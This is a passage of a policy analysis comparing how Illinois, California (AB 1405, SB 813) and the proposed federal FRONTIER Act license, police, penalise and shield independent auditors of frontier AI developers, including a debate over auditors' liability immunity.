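The FRONTIER Act ties its start date only loosely to the supply of IVOs. A single IVO with room for one client could start the one-year countdown to compulsory assessments for every very large developer. If no others qualified within the year, the remaining developers would face daily penalties for failing to hire an IVO when none was available. The Under Secretary would then be under pressure to license weak applicants. It would be safer to start the countdown only when there were enough IVOs for every covered developer, with at least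 one to spare.

A delay alone doesn't create auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's suggestion that governments give resources and funding to new organisations that want to become evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities. A small group could then qualify to test for biological risks without proving it could audit a whole company.

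### Who checks that an auditor is independent?

In Illinois, the developer is the first to check whether its auditor is independent. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that the state has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors, so officials may learn of a conflict only from the finished report. The Attorney General's remedy is then to sue the developer. Accounting firms still answer to their profession's regulators, but a specialist laboratory may have no regulator.

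Under the May amendment, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and may recommend changes to the act. If the first audits go badly, the agency could use that report to propose a registry. Funding need not be an obstacle, because Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes amendments that would charge developers fees to pay for enforcement.

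California will have more power over auditors. Under the text of AB 1405 published by CalMatters, the Government Operations Agency may investigate reports of misconduct, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

This system depends on complaints, and a developer that likes its lenient auditor will not complain. The auditor's employees are the most likely to know about a hidden conflict, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report one. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years so investigators can examine it. But before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a reasonable opportunity to "cure" the violation. An auditor found to own shares in a developer might sell them and stay on the registry,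 even though its last report would still be suspect.

SB 813 adds a separate check for IVOs. Under the enacted text, published by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, the agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. The assessor may be paid reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the results. The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failures. IVOs must also report relevant funding changes every year.

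Because nobody in California has to hire an IVO, losing the designation may do an auditor little harm, and it might continue as an ordinary registered auditor. The designation would be worth more if courts gave weight to IVOs' work. SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, so an injured person's lawyers would have a reason to look into the auditor's independence.

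### Revocation under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would check an IVO's independence before licensing it. The grounds for revoking a licence would include a loss of independence, a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a breach of the IVO's legal duties, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

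The rule on obsolete methods is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it could discourage newcomers. An organisation might spend two years developing tests and then lose its licence because a new kind of model had made them useless. The bill lets the Under Secretary specify when an IVO must take corrective action, so the rules could give an honest IVO time to update its methods. They should allow less time to correct a conflict that an IVO has concealed.

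The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs would provide a second check, covering both threats to independence and barriers to entering the market. A stricter conflict-of-interest rule may make IVOs more independent but leave too few of them. The office could recommend changes but could not discipline anyone. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be little to study.

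None of this would apply to the auditors who do the yearly compliance audits. They would need no licence, and the Government Accountability Office would not have to report on them. A large developer below the threshold for IVO assessment would be audited only by a firm that no federal agency had examined.

### What would a false certificate or a careless audit cost?

The Illinois audit clause sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report. The act's fines apply to developers, and at the signing Attorney General Kwame Raoul suggested that even the $3 million maximum might be too low, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. An auditor might still face a lawsuit for fraud or breach of contract.

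In California, an auditor that makes a false statement of compliance could lose its registration and the right to sell audits that AB 1405 covers. The law sets no fine. An analysis published by CalMatters shows that an earlier version expressly banned knowing misrepresentations in audit reports. The enacted version has no such clause, though an auditor that lied about its conflicts would usually break the independence rules anyway.

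The FRONTIER Act bans knowing misrepresentations by IVOs but sets no fine for them, because the civil penalties for breaking the IVO rules apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would risk its licence, and the person who signed could be prosecuted under a separate federal law against lying to a government agency. An IVO that was only careless would risk little more than its licence.

The FTX case shows the penalties a careless audit can bring in finance. The SEC (2024) accused the auditor, Prager Metis, of negligence-based fraud for falsely claiming in two reports that its FTX audits had met professional standards. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to a $745,000 fine, which Scholl called insubstantial. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant and accept restrictions on taking new audit clients, which may have cost it more than the fine.

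The $745,000 fine was less than a tenth of 1% of the billions of dollars FTX's investors lost. It would also be a weak deterrent in the earlier example of an auditor hoping for renewal, where a lenient report was worth $320,000 in expected profit. The fine would outweigh that profit only if the auditor had more than a 43% chance of having to pay it.

Prager Metis paid more for breaking independence rules than for the FTX audits. It agreed to pay $1.205 million in a separate case because its contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations had contained indemnity clauses, in which a client promises to cover some of the auditor's legal losses. The SEC said these clauses meant the firm was not independent of its clients. An AI developer could offer its auditor the same promise, and the Illinois audit clause does not mention indemnity.

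### Should IVOs be immune from lawsuits?

The FRONTIER Act would go much further than an indemnity. It would make a licensed IVO immune from suits over catastrophic losses, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. A company that suffered $2 billion of property damage therefore could not sue the IVO, even if the misconduct was deliberate.

Supporters of legal protection argue that firms will otherwise stay out of the market. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, says that open-ended liability discourages evaluators and leaves insurers with little basis for covering them. If an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year on a $1 million contract, a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment would, on average, cancel out that profit. After a disaster, a jury might also blame an auditor for missing something nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

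Unlimited liability would probably deter large firms more than small ones. A nonprofit with $6.5 million in assets can lose only that amount, even in a billion-dollar judgment, while a large accounting firm could lose far more. Without some protection from liability, the market might be left to organisations too small to pay large damages.

The argument against immunity is that it removes one of the few penalties for carelessness. An IVO that skipped an important test, or never asked its staff about their shares, would owe the victims nothing. Under the bill, an IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's guidance also cannot have committed willful misconduct, which gives IVOs less reason to look beyond the official checklist.

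Even victims of deliberate misconduct would have trouble proving it. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. Nor could they use freedom-of-information requests to get the reports and supporting papers held by the government. They would therefore have to make a convincing case before seeing most of the evidence.

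The immunity might not protect the specialists who are in shortest supply. It covers a licensed IVO, but the bill does not clearly extend it to subcontractors. A court might decide that subcontractors share the immunity because they would "stand in the place" of the IVO, but the rest of that clause mentions only obligations. A small laboratory could refuse to test for biological weapons risks because it might be the only organisation victims could sue.

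Firms need protection from ruinous judgments, but not this much. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection that depends on auditors following good practice and does not leave a "liability gap". Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to ten times their yearly fee and require them to insure that amount. An IVO with a $1 million contract could then lose at most $10 million. If the yearly chance of a full claim was 1%, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, which the IVO could recover by raising its fee 10%. The cap should not protect an IVO that knowingly concealed a conflict of interest.
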